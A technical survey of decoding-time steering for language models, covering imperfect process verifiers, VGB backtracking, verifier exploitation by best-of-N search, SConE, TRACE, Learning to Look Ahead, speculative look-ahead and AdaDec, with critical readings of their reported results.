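
*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a prefix scorer is slightly wrong at every step. Its example is a model that writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random and must avoid *c*. In the exact target, *a* and *b* are equally common. If the scorer overrates every text ending in *a* by 10%, multiplying the model's probabilities by these scores raises the probability of *a* at each step from 50% to 52.4%.

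For one letter, the difference is negligible. In a text of 400 letters, the average number of a's rises from 200 to about 210, roughly one standard deviation. In a text of 10,000, it rises from 5,000 to 5,238, nearly five standard deviations, so the steered texts hardly overlap with those the exact rule would produce. The error in the distribution grows with the square root of the length until it nearly reaches its maximum. Every text still avoids c, so a test that checked only for c would not detect the error.

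Their other example is a scorer that is always one token late. It gives each candidate the correct score for the text before that candidate, so all candidates get the same score and steering has no effect. The scores still contain useful information about the previous token, but the program has already accepted that token.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a scorer's errors don't build up if the scorer is consistent, meaning that its score for each text equals the average of its scores after adding each possible next token, weighted by the model's probabilities for those tokens. A consistent scorer is exactly right for some slightly different verifier. Ordinary training on sampled outcomes doesn't guarantee consistency.

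### Backtracking at random

Their algorithm, VGB, turns generation into a random walk that can add a token or erase one. Write V for the scorer's estimate of E. From the text x, the program gives each option a weight:

- adding token v: p(v | x) × V(xv)
- erasing the last token: V(x)

The walk does nothing half the time, which ensures that it converges. Otherwise, it picks an option in proportion to these weights. If the scorer is consistent, the weights for adding a token sum to V(x), the weight for erasing one, so adding and erasing are equally likely. Suppose x has a score of 0.8 but the weights for its next tokens sum to only 0.2. The earlier score was too optimistic, and the chance of erasing when the walk moves rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. The walk can therefore still remove a mistake that the scorer detects one token late.

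In the long run, the walk crosses the link between x and xv equally often in both directions, with a frequency proportional to p(xv) × V(xv). A finished text has only one link, to the same text without its last token. If the verifier scores finished text exactly, the walk therefore visits each finished text in proportion to p × φ, the target distribution. Errors on unfinished text change how long the walk takes to reach this distribution over finished texts, but not the distribution itself.

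The main guarantee assumes that the final score is exact and that every other estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true E. For a text of H tokens, the number of steps needed is then roughly

H² × (1 + ε)⁴,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The distribution of the finished texts can be made as close to the target as desired. If the estimates are within a factor of 2 and the text has 100 tokens, this comes to 160,000 steps, compared with 100 for ordinary writing. The walk may also stop on an unfinished text, and repeating it until it doesn't raises the total to the order of H³, though a modified walk brings this back to H².

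A bound on the error of every estimate is a strong assumption for a learned scorer. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for scorers that are accurate only on average over texts from the target, and it doesn't require an exact final score. Under this guarantee, VGB gives most of the target's texts a probability not far below the target's own, but it may still produce other texts too often.

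In the experiments, VGB stopped at the first finished text, which saves time but can bias the result. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote Python tests, VGB matched the correct distribution of test lengths better than choosing tokens without backtracking. The errors were 70 and 92, with standard errors of about 8 and 7. VGB did no better at matching the distribution of object types in the tests. When the task was to write a sentence without the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent. Most of these gains required extra computation.

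*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) applies the same idea to continuous data instead of tokens. In a two-dimensional test with a badly distorted scorer, the distance from the target fell from 2.78 after 512 samples per run to 1.07 after 32,768, close to the 1.00 with an exact scorer. Sequential Monte Carlo with a limited number of drafts did not remove the distortion.

### Exploiting the verifier

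Backtracking can correct errors on unfinished text only by relying on the score of the finished text. If a toxicity classifier misses a veiled insult, the exact rule treats that insult as harmless. Searching for the highest score is worse because it favours texts that the verifier overrates.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one text in a thousand is offensive but scores 0.99, while no harmless text scores above 0.98. Best-of-10 picks an offensive text about 1% of the time, best-of-100 about 10%, and best-of-1,000 about 63%. Weighting by score is much safer. If the average score is 0.5, the exact rule raises the share of offensive texts only from 0.1% to 0.2%, however long the program runs. A high strength setting removes this protection because it brings the rule close to picking the highest-scoring text.

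The danger is greater when the program scores fragments, because look-ahead may score thousands of them for one text, and the program can follow a mistake in any of those scores. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) warns that scorers of reasoning steps can overrate partial solutions and that aggressive search exploits this. Its method accepts or resamples steps at random instead of always keeping the highest score. Theoretical results also support this concern. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes earlier work in which more samples didn't reliably improve the true reward of best-of-N when the reward model was imperfect, and a form of rejection sampling reduced the problem.

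Botta and colleagues' test-writing experiment shows a decline of this kind. The program sampled several candidates for each line and kept the one with the highest score. With two candidates, 68% of the requested tests were distinct and correct, but this fell to 62% with four and 56% with eight, compared with 66% without selection. Exploitation isn't the only possible cause, because always keeping the highest-scoring candidate also makes the tests more alike, and duplicates didn't count.

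Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method, Cascade Reward Sampling, can exploit errors in the reward model, and their results with Mistral 7B are consistent with such exploitation. Best-of-20 raised the average score from the steering reward model from 5.1 to 7.6, and GPT-4's rating out of 10 from 7.05 to 7.45. Cascade Reward Sampling raised the reward further, to 12.5, but the rating only to 7.65. The second gain in reward was almost twice the first, while the second gain in rating was half the first.

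## Estimating the future without writing out each continuation

Sampled look-ahead gives a noisy estimate of E, the average score over all continuations, and greedy look-ahead uses only one continuation. SConE, TRACE and Learning to Look Ahead instead use a simpler model that approximates the language model, which lets them average over vast numbers of continuations at once. SConE builds a new approximation around each draft, while the other two train one in advance.

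### SConE: one draft and the verifier's slope

Ahmed and colleagues' method, SConE (Semantic Control Estimator), takes the 10 most probable next tokens and drafts a rough continuation of each. ModernBERT, a masked language model that predicts missing tokens from the text on both sides, then revises each draft by repeatedly refilling parts of it. It can change several positions at once, though some updates may then rely on a slightly outdated version of the draft. This should be faster than having the language model write one token after another, but the paper gives no running times, and in the experiments the language model still supplied 25 tokens to start each draft.

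The verifier scores the draft and also reports its gradient. A neural verifier represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient gives the amount by which the score would change if those numbers changed slightly. Meanwhile, ModernBERT gives the probability of every alternative token at each position, given the rest of the draft. These probabilities define a neighbourhood of similar texts, and the program can compute their average embedding without listing them. With s for the draft, the estimate is

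E ≈ φ(s) + ∇φ(s) · (average embedding of similar texts − average embedding of s).

The first term is ordinary look-ahead with one continuation. The second corrects it for the other texts that could have appeared nearby.

In the earlier example, "a real" led to "gentleman" 55% of the time, with a score of 0.95, and to an insult 45% of the time, with a score of 0.05. Suppose that a single number represents each ending, 1 for "gentleman" and 0 for the insult, and that the score follows an S-shaped curve between them with a slope of 0.27 at both ends. The average embedding is 0.55. If the draft says "gentleman", the estimate is

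0.95 + 0.27 × (0.55 − 1) = 0.83.

If the draft contains the insult, the estimate is 0.05 + 0.27 × 0.55 = 0.20. Both estimates are still far from the true average of 0.545, but they are closer than the raw scores of 0.95 and 0.05. In this example, the correction reduces the typical error about as much as averaging a second sample would.

The formula assumes that the score changes linearly as the text moves away from the draft. The estimate is poor when the verifier is very confident, because its curve is nearly flat at both ends. With scores of 0.99 and 0.01, the slope at "gentleman" would be only 0.09, and the estimate would be 0.95 when the true average is 0.55.

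The positions in the neighbourhood are also independent of each other once the draft is fixed. If the draft is "a real pain in the neck", the program can count "a real gentleman in the neck" as a likely text, because it considers each replacement without the other changes it would require. A continuation that differs from the draft in many places gets very little weight, even if the language model would often generate it. The many texts that SConE averages over are therefore mostly variations on one draft.

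The published algorithm also departs from the exact rule in its last step, where it passes the ten estimates through a softmax and multiplies the token probabilities by the results. The softmax at least keeps the weights positive when a linear estimate falls below zero.

### What SConE achieved

Ahmed and colleagues tested SConE on Llama-3.2 1B with 400 prompts, half of them toxic. The model generated 10 outputs of up to 25 tokens for each prompt. Their main measure was the share of prompts with at least one toxic output, and they used a much larger Llama model to measure perplexity. Best-of-N picked each output from 10 drafts.

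| Aim | Method | Prompts with a toxic output | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unsteered | 37.25% | 12.2 |
| Away from toxicity | Best-of-10 | 2.75% | 15.5 |
| Away from toxicity | SConE | 0.25% | 14.9 |
| Toward toxicity | Best-of-10 | 62.5% | 14.0 |
| Toward toxicity | SConE | 93.75% | 23.9 |

When steering away from toxicity, SConE failed on one prompt and best-of-10 on eleven. That is a real difference, but there was little room for improvement. The difference is much larger when steering toward toxicity, and most of it comes from the harmless prompts, where best-of-10 produced a toxic output for 37% of prompts and SConE for 88%.

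The same classifier steered the text and graded it. Best-of-10 also used this classifier, so it had the same advantage in principle, but it scored only 10 texts per output. SConE scores 10 candidates at each of up to 25 steps, or up to 250 texts per output, so it has far more chances to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Grading with a second toxicity classifier would have made the result more convincing. The experiments also include no one-token method such as DExperts, so they can't show whether SConE's extra computation is worthwhile.

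On film reviews, SConE raised the average sentiment score from 0.57 to 0.93. The comparison with best-of-N is unusable because the first version of the paper reports conflicting figures for best-of-N. The table gives 95.83% for the share of prompts with a positive output and 15.24% for the average lowest score, while the text gives about 70.8% for both. The abstract of Ahmed and colleagues' later NeurIPS version drops an earlier claim of success rates above 95% and gives no sentiment figures that would resolve the conflict.

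The table's figures also look wrong. For 95.5% of prompts, at least one of ten unsteered reviews scored above 0.8, so keeping the best of ten should give an average of at least 0.76 or so. The table lists an average of 0.61 for best-of-N, barely above the unsteered model's.

### Why steering toward a rare concept costs more

Under the exact rule, the KL divergence from the original model is −ln Z, where Z is the share of the original model's texts that have the wanted property. This also gives a rough prediction for perplexity. If steered texts are as varied as unsteered ones and have T tokens, the original model's perplexity on them rises by a factor of

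(1/Z)^(1/T).

For texts of 25 tokens, excluding a concept found in 2% of texts raises perplexity by about 0.1%, while requiring it raises perplexity by 17%. Requiring a concept found in only 0.1% of texts raises perplexity by 32%.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute SConE's higher perplexity to the rarity of toxic text. The best-of-10 results show how rare it is after a harmless prompt. Best-of-10 kept the most toxic draft from each group of 10, so it wrote 100 drafts per prompt if each output had its own group. For 63% of the harmless prompts, it still found nothing the classifier called toxic. SConE produced toxic text for most of these prompts by choosing tokens the model would seldom have chosen on its own, often at several steps in a row.

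Steering raises perplexity when the wanted text is rare, whether the program steers toward an attribute or away from it. Positive film reviews are common, and steering toward them left SConE's perplexity almost unchanged, at 21.0 compared with 21.2 for unsteered text. If nearly everything a model wrote were toxic, steering away from toxicity would raise perplexity more than steering toward it.

One-token methods also work less well when steering toward text the model rarely produces. Liu and colleagues used DExperts to steer GPT-2 toward positive sentiment. After neutral prompts, the share of positive continuations rose from 50% to 94%. After prompts that had led only to negative continuations, the same steering strength raised it from 0% to 36%. Across both kinds of prompt, steered text had a perplexity of 46, compared with 29 for unsteered text.

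Rarity probably doesn't explain all of SConE's rise in perplexity. The increase from 12.2 to 23.9 is 96%, which by the rough formula would match a property found in about one text in 20 million. This model produces toxic text far more often than that. Toxic language may be harder for the larger model to predict, and a few very strange outputs can raise the average. Best-of-10 also had a higher perplexity when steering away than when steering toward, the opposite of what rarity would predict, so small differences in this table aren't very reliable.

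Errors in the estimate of E are another likely cause, because they do more damage when the target is rare. Suppose the program estimates 5% for both tokens in the earlier pair, whose continuations are actually toxic 5% and 2% of the time. The error changes the odds between the tokens by only 3% when steering away from toxicity, but by a factor of 2.5 when steering toward it. The program can then reject a plausible token without producing more of the concept.

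A large move away from the original model isn't always harmful. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) considers a formal rule that all real text obeys but a model sometimes breaks. Conditioning the model on that rule brings it closer to the true distribution by exactly −ln Z, where Z is the probability that the original model's text obeys the rule. The lower that probability, the more the model improves. Real text isn't always toxic or polite, so steering a model toward either usually moves it away from ordinary text.

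### TRACE: a stand-in with a small memory

TRACE, from Weng and colleagues, estimates the language model's future text by using a hidden Markov model in its place. This is a much simpler text generator that is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states, 4,096 in TRACE. At each step, it moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current one, then generates a token with probabilities that depend only on the new state. The states have no assigned meanings. They are learned by training the hidden Markov model to reproduce the language model's text as closely as possible, using 10 million samples.

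The hidden Markov model only estimates E. The language model still supplies the probability of each next token, so the text is less crude than what a hidden Markov model would generate alone.

The verifier has to be simple too. TRACE requires a classifier that gives every token v in the vocabulary a fixed weight w(v) between 0 and 1, and scores a text by multiplying the weights of its tokens:

φ(text) = w(first token) × w(second token) × … × w(last token).

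A product like this splits into a part for the tokens already written and a part for those still to come. The future part depends only on the hidden state and the number of tokens left, so the program can work it out before any writing begins. Let F(z, r) be the average product of the next r weights when the hidden Markov model is in state z. With no tokens left, F is 1. Otherwise,

F(z, r) = Σ q(z′ | z) · u(z′) · F(z′, r − 1), summed over all next states z′,

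where q is the probability of moving from z to z′, and u(z′) is the average weight of a token written in state z′. The estimate for a candidate v is then

E(xv) ≈ (product of the weights in xv) × Σ q(z | xv) · F(z, r), summed over all states z.

Suppose there are only two states, "calm" and "hostile", and the model stays in the same state 90% of the time. In the calm state 1% of tokens are insults, and in the hostile state 40% are. Insults have a weight of 0.1 and all other tokens a weight of 1, so u is 0.991 for calm and 0.64 for hostile. The table of future scores is then:

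| Tokens left | From calm | From hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.675 |
| 2 | 0.896 | 0.484 |

If "friendly" makes the calm state 95% likely and "complete" makes it only 30% likely, their scores with two tokens left are 0.88 and 0.61. Neither word is an insult, so both have a weight of 1, and the scores differ only because of what is likely to follow.

With 4,096 states and 20 tokens left, the table needs about 82,000 numbers to cover all of the roughly 10^94 possible continuations. The program computes the table once for each concept and text length, then reuses it for every prompt. The sum has no sampling noise, but it is exact only for the hidden Markov model and the simple classifier, not for the language model and verifier that someone wants to use.

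### What a product of token weights leaves out

A classifier that multiplies fixed token weights ignores context, as SWAI's table of token scores does, so "stupid" lowers the score equally in "you are stupid" and "nobody should call you stupid". Weng and colleagues compared such a classifier with a neural one on how well each reproduced the scores of a stronger toxicity classifier. The fixed-weight classifier had a cross-entropy loss of 0.386 and the neural one 0.007 (lower is better). For political content, the losses were 0.0064 and 0.0003.

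The product is better suited to scoring the absence of an attribute than its presence, because a single low weight lowers the score of the whole text and no later token can raise it again. Weng and colleagues therefore fit classifiers for non-toxic and non-political text. They minimise the squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and target scores, which penalises errors most heavily on texts that should score near zero. For example, a prediction of 0.5 gives a loss of 2.6 when the target is 0.1, but only 0.35 when the target is 0.9.

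TRACE also makes the targets stricter before training. A text with a 50% chance of being non-toxic gets a new target of 0.95, one with 40% gets 0.26, and one with 20% gets about 0.00002. Under the exact rule, the last text would keep 20% of its weight. Some of TRACE's control therefore comes from using a stricter target than the exact rule for the original classifier. An optional second adjustment during writing controls the strength of the steering, and increasing it lowers toxicity but raises perplexity.

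In one experiment, TRACE imitated 76 characters, learning each from about 300 question-and-answer pairs. Asked to define freedom as Thor, the steered model began with "Loki, the son of Odin", which is more about Thor's world than in Thor's voice. One would expect this from a table of token weights. Weng and colleagues report that TRACE beat prompting for most characters, but they graded the outputs with the same token-weight classifier, and the prompted model, GPT-2 Large, was not trained to follow instructions.

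### TRACE compared with one-token methods

The main test used the same setup as the DExperts paper, again with GPT-2 Large. Diversity is the number of distinct two-word sequences divided by text length, and time is given relative to the unsteered model.

| Method | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic output | Perplexity | Diversity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.6 | 0.87 | 1.0 |
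| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.84 | 2–3 |
| FUDGE | 0.302 | 37.1% | 13.0 | 0.78 | not given |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 | 2–3 |
| TRACE | 0.187 | 2.6% | 27.5 | 0.87 | 1.1 |
| TRACE, stricter | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.8 | 0.85 | 1.1 |

The toxicity comparison is unfair to the older methods. Weng and colleagues copied the older methods' results from earlier papers, and the toxicity classifier, Google's Perspective API, had changed in the meantime. When Liu and colleagues tested unsteered GPT-2 Large in 2021, 52% of prompts had a toxic output, compared with 25.4% in Weng and colleagues' table. In the full table, PPLM appears to double the toxicity of the model it steers because its figure of 51.8% comes from the earlier test.

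Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) documented the change in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. When they rescored the collection these prompts come from, the number counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They advise researchers to rescore old outputs before comparing them with new ones. Deng and Raffel's rescoring gave 2.1% for DExperts, about the same as TRACE if the classifier changed little after that.

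TRACE's lower perplexity is better supported, because unsteered GPT-2 scored almost the same in both papers (25.6 and 25.5). FUDGE's perplexity is lower still, but perplexity that far below unsteered text's, combined with low diversity, usually means the text is repetitive.

Some of the times are also copied. TRACE's ratio of 1.1 is plausible because its table is computed in advance, which leaves little extra work per token. That ratio applies to generating one text at a time. GeDi's ratio of 2 to 3 is higher than the 1.6 reported in its own paper. Training the stand-in takes about 20 hours on one graphics card, including 18 hours to generate the samples. After that, adding a new concept takes about 10 seconds, compared with 5 hours for GeDi and between 3 minutes and 16 hours for DExperts. This favours TRACE when one model must handle many concepts.

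Weng and colleagues ran one strong competitor themselves, the fine-tuning method DPO. DPO and basic TRACE both produced a toxic output on 2.6% of prompts, but DPO's diversity fell to 0.76, while TRACE kept the unsteered model's 0.87. On the newer Gemma-2B, 23% of prompts had a toxic output without steering, 6% with DPO and 2% with TRACE, though TRACE raised perplexity from 15.8 to 17.7. With a stand-in trained on 1 million samples instead of 10 million, toxicity was slightly higher, at 3%, but perplexity was lower, at 16.8. More training data therefore seems to have strengthened the steering without clearly improving the trade-off between toxicity and perplexity.

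Steering toward politics raised perplexity more than steering away from toxicity. On 7,500 prompts, basic TRACE raised the average political score from 0.17 to 0.33 and perplexity from 25.7 to 29.3. The stricter version reached a score of 0.51 with a perplexity of 32.5. Removing most of the toxicity raised perplexity only to 27.3. These are different concepts with different classifiers, but the result fits the account of rare concepts, since few of these prompts lead to political text. TRACE could also steer toward politics and away from toxicity at once by multiplying the two estimates. Combining the stricter political setting with the basic toxicity setting gave a political score of 0.52, with toxic outputs for 2.4% of prompts.

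### Learning to Look Ahead: restoring the context

A hidden Markov model with 4,096 states can use at most 12 bits of information about the preceding text, because that text affects its forecast only through a choice among those states. In practice, it uses the context poorly even within this limit. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "they fired the coach after just one". Changing "coach" to "employee" barely alters the model's forecast, although it should make "season" and "game" much less likely.

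Learning to Look Ahead uses the language model to estimate the starting state of a hidden Markov model. GPT-2 Large already summarises the text in 1,280 internal values, and one added layer turns these into a probability for each of the 4,096 states. The hidden Markov model then takes a single step to account for each candidate token, and the program looks up the future scores in a fixed table, as in TRACE.

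Learning to Look Ahead changes only the hidden Markov model's starting probabilities, so the table stays valid and writing takes 1.14 times as long as without steering. Two alternatives would need more computation. Running the language model again with each candidate added would capture the context even better, but it would need a separate run for every candidate. If the network produced a whole new hidden Markov model for each text, the table would have to be rebuilt after every token, and the work would grow with the square of the text's length.

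The added context improves the forecast most over the next few tokens. Compared with an ordinary hidden Markov model, perplexity fell by 60% for the next token but only by about 10 to 15% over whole continuations. This makes sense because the better starting state matters less after the hidden Markov model has gone through several transitions.

For steering, the gain over TRACE is tiny:

| Method | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic output | Perplexity |
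|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 Large | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.6 |
| TRACE, stricter | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.8 |
| Learning to Look Ahead | 0.152 | 1.5% | 29.8 |

The paper's appendix labels the fall from 25.4% to 1.5% as a fall in the probability of a toxic output, but the main text calls it average toxicity in one place and maximum toxicity in another. The difference between 1.6% and 1.5% is about 10 prompts in 10,000, which chance could easily produce. The difference in average highest toxicity may be real, but better use of context isn't the only possible cause. Yidou-Weng and colleagues trained their stand-in on continuations of prompts from the same collection as the test prompts, while TRACE learned from text that GPT-2 wrote without prompts. Training both on the same text would separate the two effects. The gain may be small because the token-weight classifier, which both methods use,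 is now the weaker part.

The method also worked on longer text. With continuations of 1,000 tokens and a look-ahead of 128, average highest toxicity fell from 0.37 to 0.16, and perplexity stayed at about 13.7. The method worked less well when Qwen2-VL, a model that takes images as input, wrote captions for hateful memes. One toxicity measure fell from 0.249 to 0.188, but perplexity rose from 2.4 to 3.6. A prompt asking for inoffensive captions lowered toxicity less, to 0.224, but raised perplexity only to 2.5.

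For rules that a simple program can check, such a stand-in doesn't need the token-weight classifier. When a sentence must contain every word on a list, the program can track which words have already appeared and compute the chance that the rest will follow. It rejects a candidate only when no continuation could still satisfy the rule. In Yidou-Weng and colleagues' tests, both the ordinary hidden Markov model and Learning to Look Ahead therefore used all the required words every time, compared with 98.8% for NeuroLogic A\*esque and 47% for FUDGE. The added context affected only sentence quality. BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human-written references, rose from 0.290 to 0.321 in the main test. With sentences limited to 20 tokens, the one-layer version raised it only from 0.301 to 0.303.

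## What look-ahead costs and how the cost is cut

TRACE and Learning to Look Ahead add only 10 to 14% to generation time because they train a stand-in for the language model in advance and work only with certain kinds of verifier. Greedy look-ahead uses the language model itself and works with any verifier, so all of its computation happens during generation.

### Counting the work

A language model runs once for each token it produces. To choose one token, greedy look-ahead runs the model once to find k candidates and k × d more times to write d tokens after each of them, then calls the verifier k times. With k = 5 and d = 10, each token kept takes 51 runs and 5 verifier calls. A 100-token reply therefore takes 5,100 runs, compared with 100 without look-ahead.

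| Method | Model runs per token kept | Scorer or verifier calls per token kept | Runs that must follow one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, or a fixed table of token scores | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prefix scorer on 5 candidates | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Best of 5 blocks of 10 tokens | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Greedy look-ahead, k = 5, d = 10 | 51 | 5 | 11 |

A prefix scorer and a verifier both take five calls here, so they differ in the 50 extra runs of the language model that look-ahead needs. Reusing tokens from the previous step avoids some of these runs. The greedy continuation of the kept candidate is also the start of the look-ahead for the most probable candidate at the next step. That look-ahead then needs one new token instead of ten, and the next set of candidates has already been computed, so the total falls from 51 runs to 41.

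The verifier's share of the computation depends on its size. If it rereads the whole reply at each call, it reads about 30,000 tokens over a 100-token reply, not counting the prompt. This takes about a fifth as much arithmetic as writing the continuations if the verifier has a thirtieth of the language model's parameters, and six times as much if it is as large as the language model.

### Total work and waiting time

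The five continuations don't depend on one another, so the hardware can generate them in parallel, but the ten tokens within each have to be generated in order. The user therefore waits for about 11 model runs per token instead of 51, plus one round of scoring.

When a chip serves a single user, it usually spends more time fetching the model's weights from memory than calculating with them, so generating five continuations takes little longer than generating one. On a busy server, other users' requests would fill that spare capacity, so the operator pays for all 51 runs. Raising k mainly increases computation and memory use, while raising d also makes the user wait longer.

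Some tasks justify a lot of computation. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues used sampled look-ahead to solve 94% of HumanEval's short programming problems, with about 144,000 tokens per problem. Few people would wait for that much computation on a simpler task, such as writing a polite email.

### A draft model writes the look-ahead

Nakshatri and colleagues reduce the computation look-ahead requires by using a draft model, a small, fast model that generates tokens for a larger one. In their simpler version, which they use as a baseline, the draft model generates all the continuations and everything else stays the same. The large model then runs once per token, but the draft model still generates k × d tokens.

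Their main method, Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads, borrows a technique called speculative decoding. A large model can read several tokens in a single run, although it can write only one. In speculative decoding, the draft model writes a few tokens, the large model reads them all at once, and the program keeps those that come before the first disagreement. One run of the large model can therefore yield several tokens. Nakshatri and colleagues add a verifier:

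1. The draft model writes d tokens, always the most probable ones.
2. The large model reads them in one run and accepts them up to the first one that differs from its own most probable token.
3. The verifier scores the text up to that point.
4. The program compares the share of accepted tokens, and the verifier's score, with two thresholds.

Four cases follow:

| Share accepted by the large model | Verifier's score | What the program does |
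|---|---|---|
| High | High | Keeps all the accepted tokens |
| High | Low | Takes the large model's k most probable tokens, has the draft model continue each, and keeps the token with the best score |
| Low | High | Lets the large model write a token or so itself, checks it with a drafted look-ahead, and compares k candidates if the score is too low |
| Low | Low | Does the same as when the share is low and the score is high |

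Suppose the text is "The new neighbour is a" and the draft model continues with "friendly man who helps people". If the large model accepts the first four words and the verifier scores them as harmless, the program keeps four words from one run of the large model. If the draft is "complete idiot" and the large model accepts it, the verifier gives it a low score, and the program has to use look-ahead to compare "complete", "friendly" and "real".

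The paper is inconsistent about what happens to "complete idiot". In the written description, the program discards the drafted tokens, but in the pseudocode it keeps the accepted ones and steers only the next token, which would leave the insult in place.

### How much speed it gains and how much control it loses

The tests used k = 3, with d = 3 for sentences that must contain every word on a list and d = 5 for harmless replies. By the count above, plain look-ahead should take at most 10 and 16 runs per token. It took 8.6 to 9.0 on the first task and 14.0 to 15.4 on the second, probably because some continuations reached the end of the text early. Writing greedily takes one run per token, so plain look-ahead took 8.6 to 15.4 times as many runs.

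The fastest speculative version paired OPT-13B with a draft model of 125 million parameters and ran 12.15 times faster than plain look-ahead. It gave 87.85% harmless replies, compared with 91.75% for plain look-ahead and 80.3% for greedy writing. Its cost was only about 1.2 times that of greedy writing. The table gives the results for every pair of models, with the speed-up over plain look-ahead in brackets:

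| Large model and draft model | All words used, drafted look-ahead | All words used, speculative | Harmless, drafted look-ahead | Harmless, speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B, 125M | 81.7% (5.4×) | 79.8% (5.5×) | 89.7% (7.2×) | 87.9% (12.2×) |
| OPT-13B, 350M | 84.4% (4.1×) | 81.2% (4.5×) | 90.4% (4.9×) | 85.7% (9.1×) |
| OPT-13B, 1.3B | 87.5% (3.9×) | 81.7% (5.0×) | 90.6% (4.3×) | 86.1% (8.9×) |
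| Bloomz-7.1B, 560M | 92.3% (2.5×) | 92.5% (3.5×) | 85.8% (2.8×) | 82.2% (3.2×) |
| Bloomz-7.1B, 1.7B | 93.9% (2.3×) | 92.1% (3.5×) | 86.9% (2.5×) | 82.2% (3.4×) |
| Qwen1.5-7B, 0.5B | 94.3% (2.5×) | 93.0% (3.0×) | 97.3% (2.4×) | 95.6% (5.4×) |
| Qwen1.5-7B, 1.8B | 95.6% (2.3×) | 93.7% (3.0×) | 96.7% (2.2×) | 95.7% (6.3×) |

The speculative method kept between 47% and 76% of the improvement that plain look-ahead made over greedy writing. Drafted look-ahead usually kept more of that improvement but ran more slowly. On the word lists with the smallest OPT draft, the speculative method was barely faster than drafted look-ahead and did slightly worse.

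Some of the lost control probably comes from how Nakshatri and colleagues chose the thresholds. They took the ten fastest combinations on a validation set and picked the one with the best control. For harmlessness, this gave all seven model pairs the lowest score threshold tried. A stricter threshold would reject more drafted text and slow generation, but it might recover some of the lost control.

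The draft model can be useful even if it is bad at the task. On its own, the smallest OPT model used every required word in only 1.5% of validation examples, yet its look-aheads raised OPT-13B from 60.8% to 81.7% on the test set. The large model still supplies the candidates, and a rough look-ahead is often enough to rank them. But the draft model must be fast. The smallest OPT model takes 8% of OPT-13B's time per token, while the Bloomz and Qwen drafts take 31 to 41% of their large models' time, which explains much of the difference in speed-up.

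Nakshatri and colleagues calculated these speed-ups from the number of model runs:

cost per token = c × (runs of the draft model) + (runs of the large model),

where c is the draft model's time per token divided by the large model's. For the fastest version, this gives 0.077 × 8.51 + 0.56 = 1.22, compared with 14.72 for plain look-ahead.

The formula ignores the verifier's time, which Nakshatri and colleagues found negligible. A slower verifier would matter more, because the fastest version does so little other work. The program scores each drafted look-ahead once, so the fastest version makes about 1.7 verifier calls per token, compared with 3 for plain look-ahead. The speed-up would fall from 12 times to about 11 if each call took a tenth as long as a run of the large model, and to about 6 if each took as long as a full run.

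The formula also counts the three continuations as if they were generated one after another. Generating them in parallel would shorten the wait for plain look-ahead from about 15 runs per token to 6, and the speculative method would then be roughly 5 to 8 times faster than plain look-ahead. The figure of 12 therefore reflects the computation saved better than the time saved.

The tests compared speculative look-ahead with greedy decoding, beam search, ordinary sampling and the two other kinds of look-ahead, but not with any one-token steering method. Speculative look-ahead has 1.2 times the cost of greedy decoding, about the same as Reward-Augmented Decoding on a large model. Without a direct comparison, we can't tell which of the two gives more control at that cost.

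Draft models can also do part of the steering. In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025), only the draft model has been fine-tuned to follow human preferences. The large model accepts or rejects the drafted tokens under a modified rule that keeps those preferences in the output. This removes the look-ahead, but each new concept requires training a new draft model. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) combines samples from a draft model with a reward model and a soft form of best-of-N. It reports cutting total waiting time by up to 28% on reasoning benchmarks, a much smaller saving than Nakshatri and colleagues calculate, although the baselines differ.

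### Looking ahead only when the model is uncertain

Most tokens don't need a look-ahead, because the model is almost sure what comes next and is usually right. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDec*, use this to save work when a model writes code. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is

−Σ p(v | x) · ln p(v | x), summed over all possible next tokens v.

Entropy is zero when one token is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads out. The four candidates after "So long and thanks for" have an entropy of 1.21.

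He et al. examined 46 incorrect programs written by a 6.7-billion-parameter model and marked where each one departed from a correct solution. The median entropy at those points was 1.26, compared with 0.03 elsewhere, and the right token was often the model's second or third choice. For each model, they then used at least about 100,000 predictions to find the entropy above which the top choice is likely to be wrong. These thresholds ranged from 0.62 to 1.32.

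When entropy exceeds the threshold, AdaDec takes the 3 most probable tokens, greedily writes 5 more after each, and keeps the candidate whose text has the highest average log-probability. It looked ahead like this at 6.75% of steps on average. Each look-ahead adds 15 tokens, so AdaDec writes about one extra token for each one it keeps, compared with 15 if it looked ahead at every step.

He and colleagues tested nine models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The gains are in the share of problems solved at the first attempt, compared with greedy writing, and the times are averages per problem:

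| Benchmark | Gain, beam search | Gain, AdaDec | Greedy time | Added by beam search | Added by AdaDec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 3.1 points | 3.6 points | 6.4 s | 7.4 s | 0.8 s |
| MBPP+ | 4.0 points | 7.6 points | 2.9 s | 2.1 s | 0.3 s |
| DevEval | 1.5 points | 4.5 points | 20.4 s | 24.6 s | 7.5 s |

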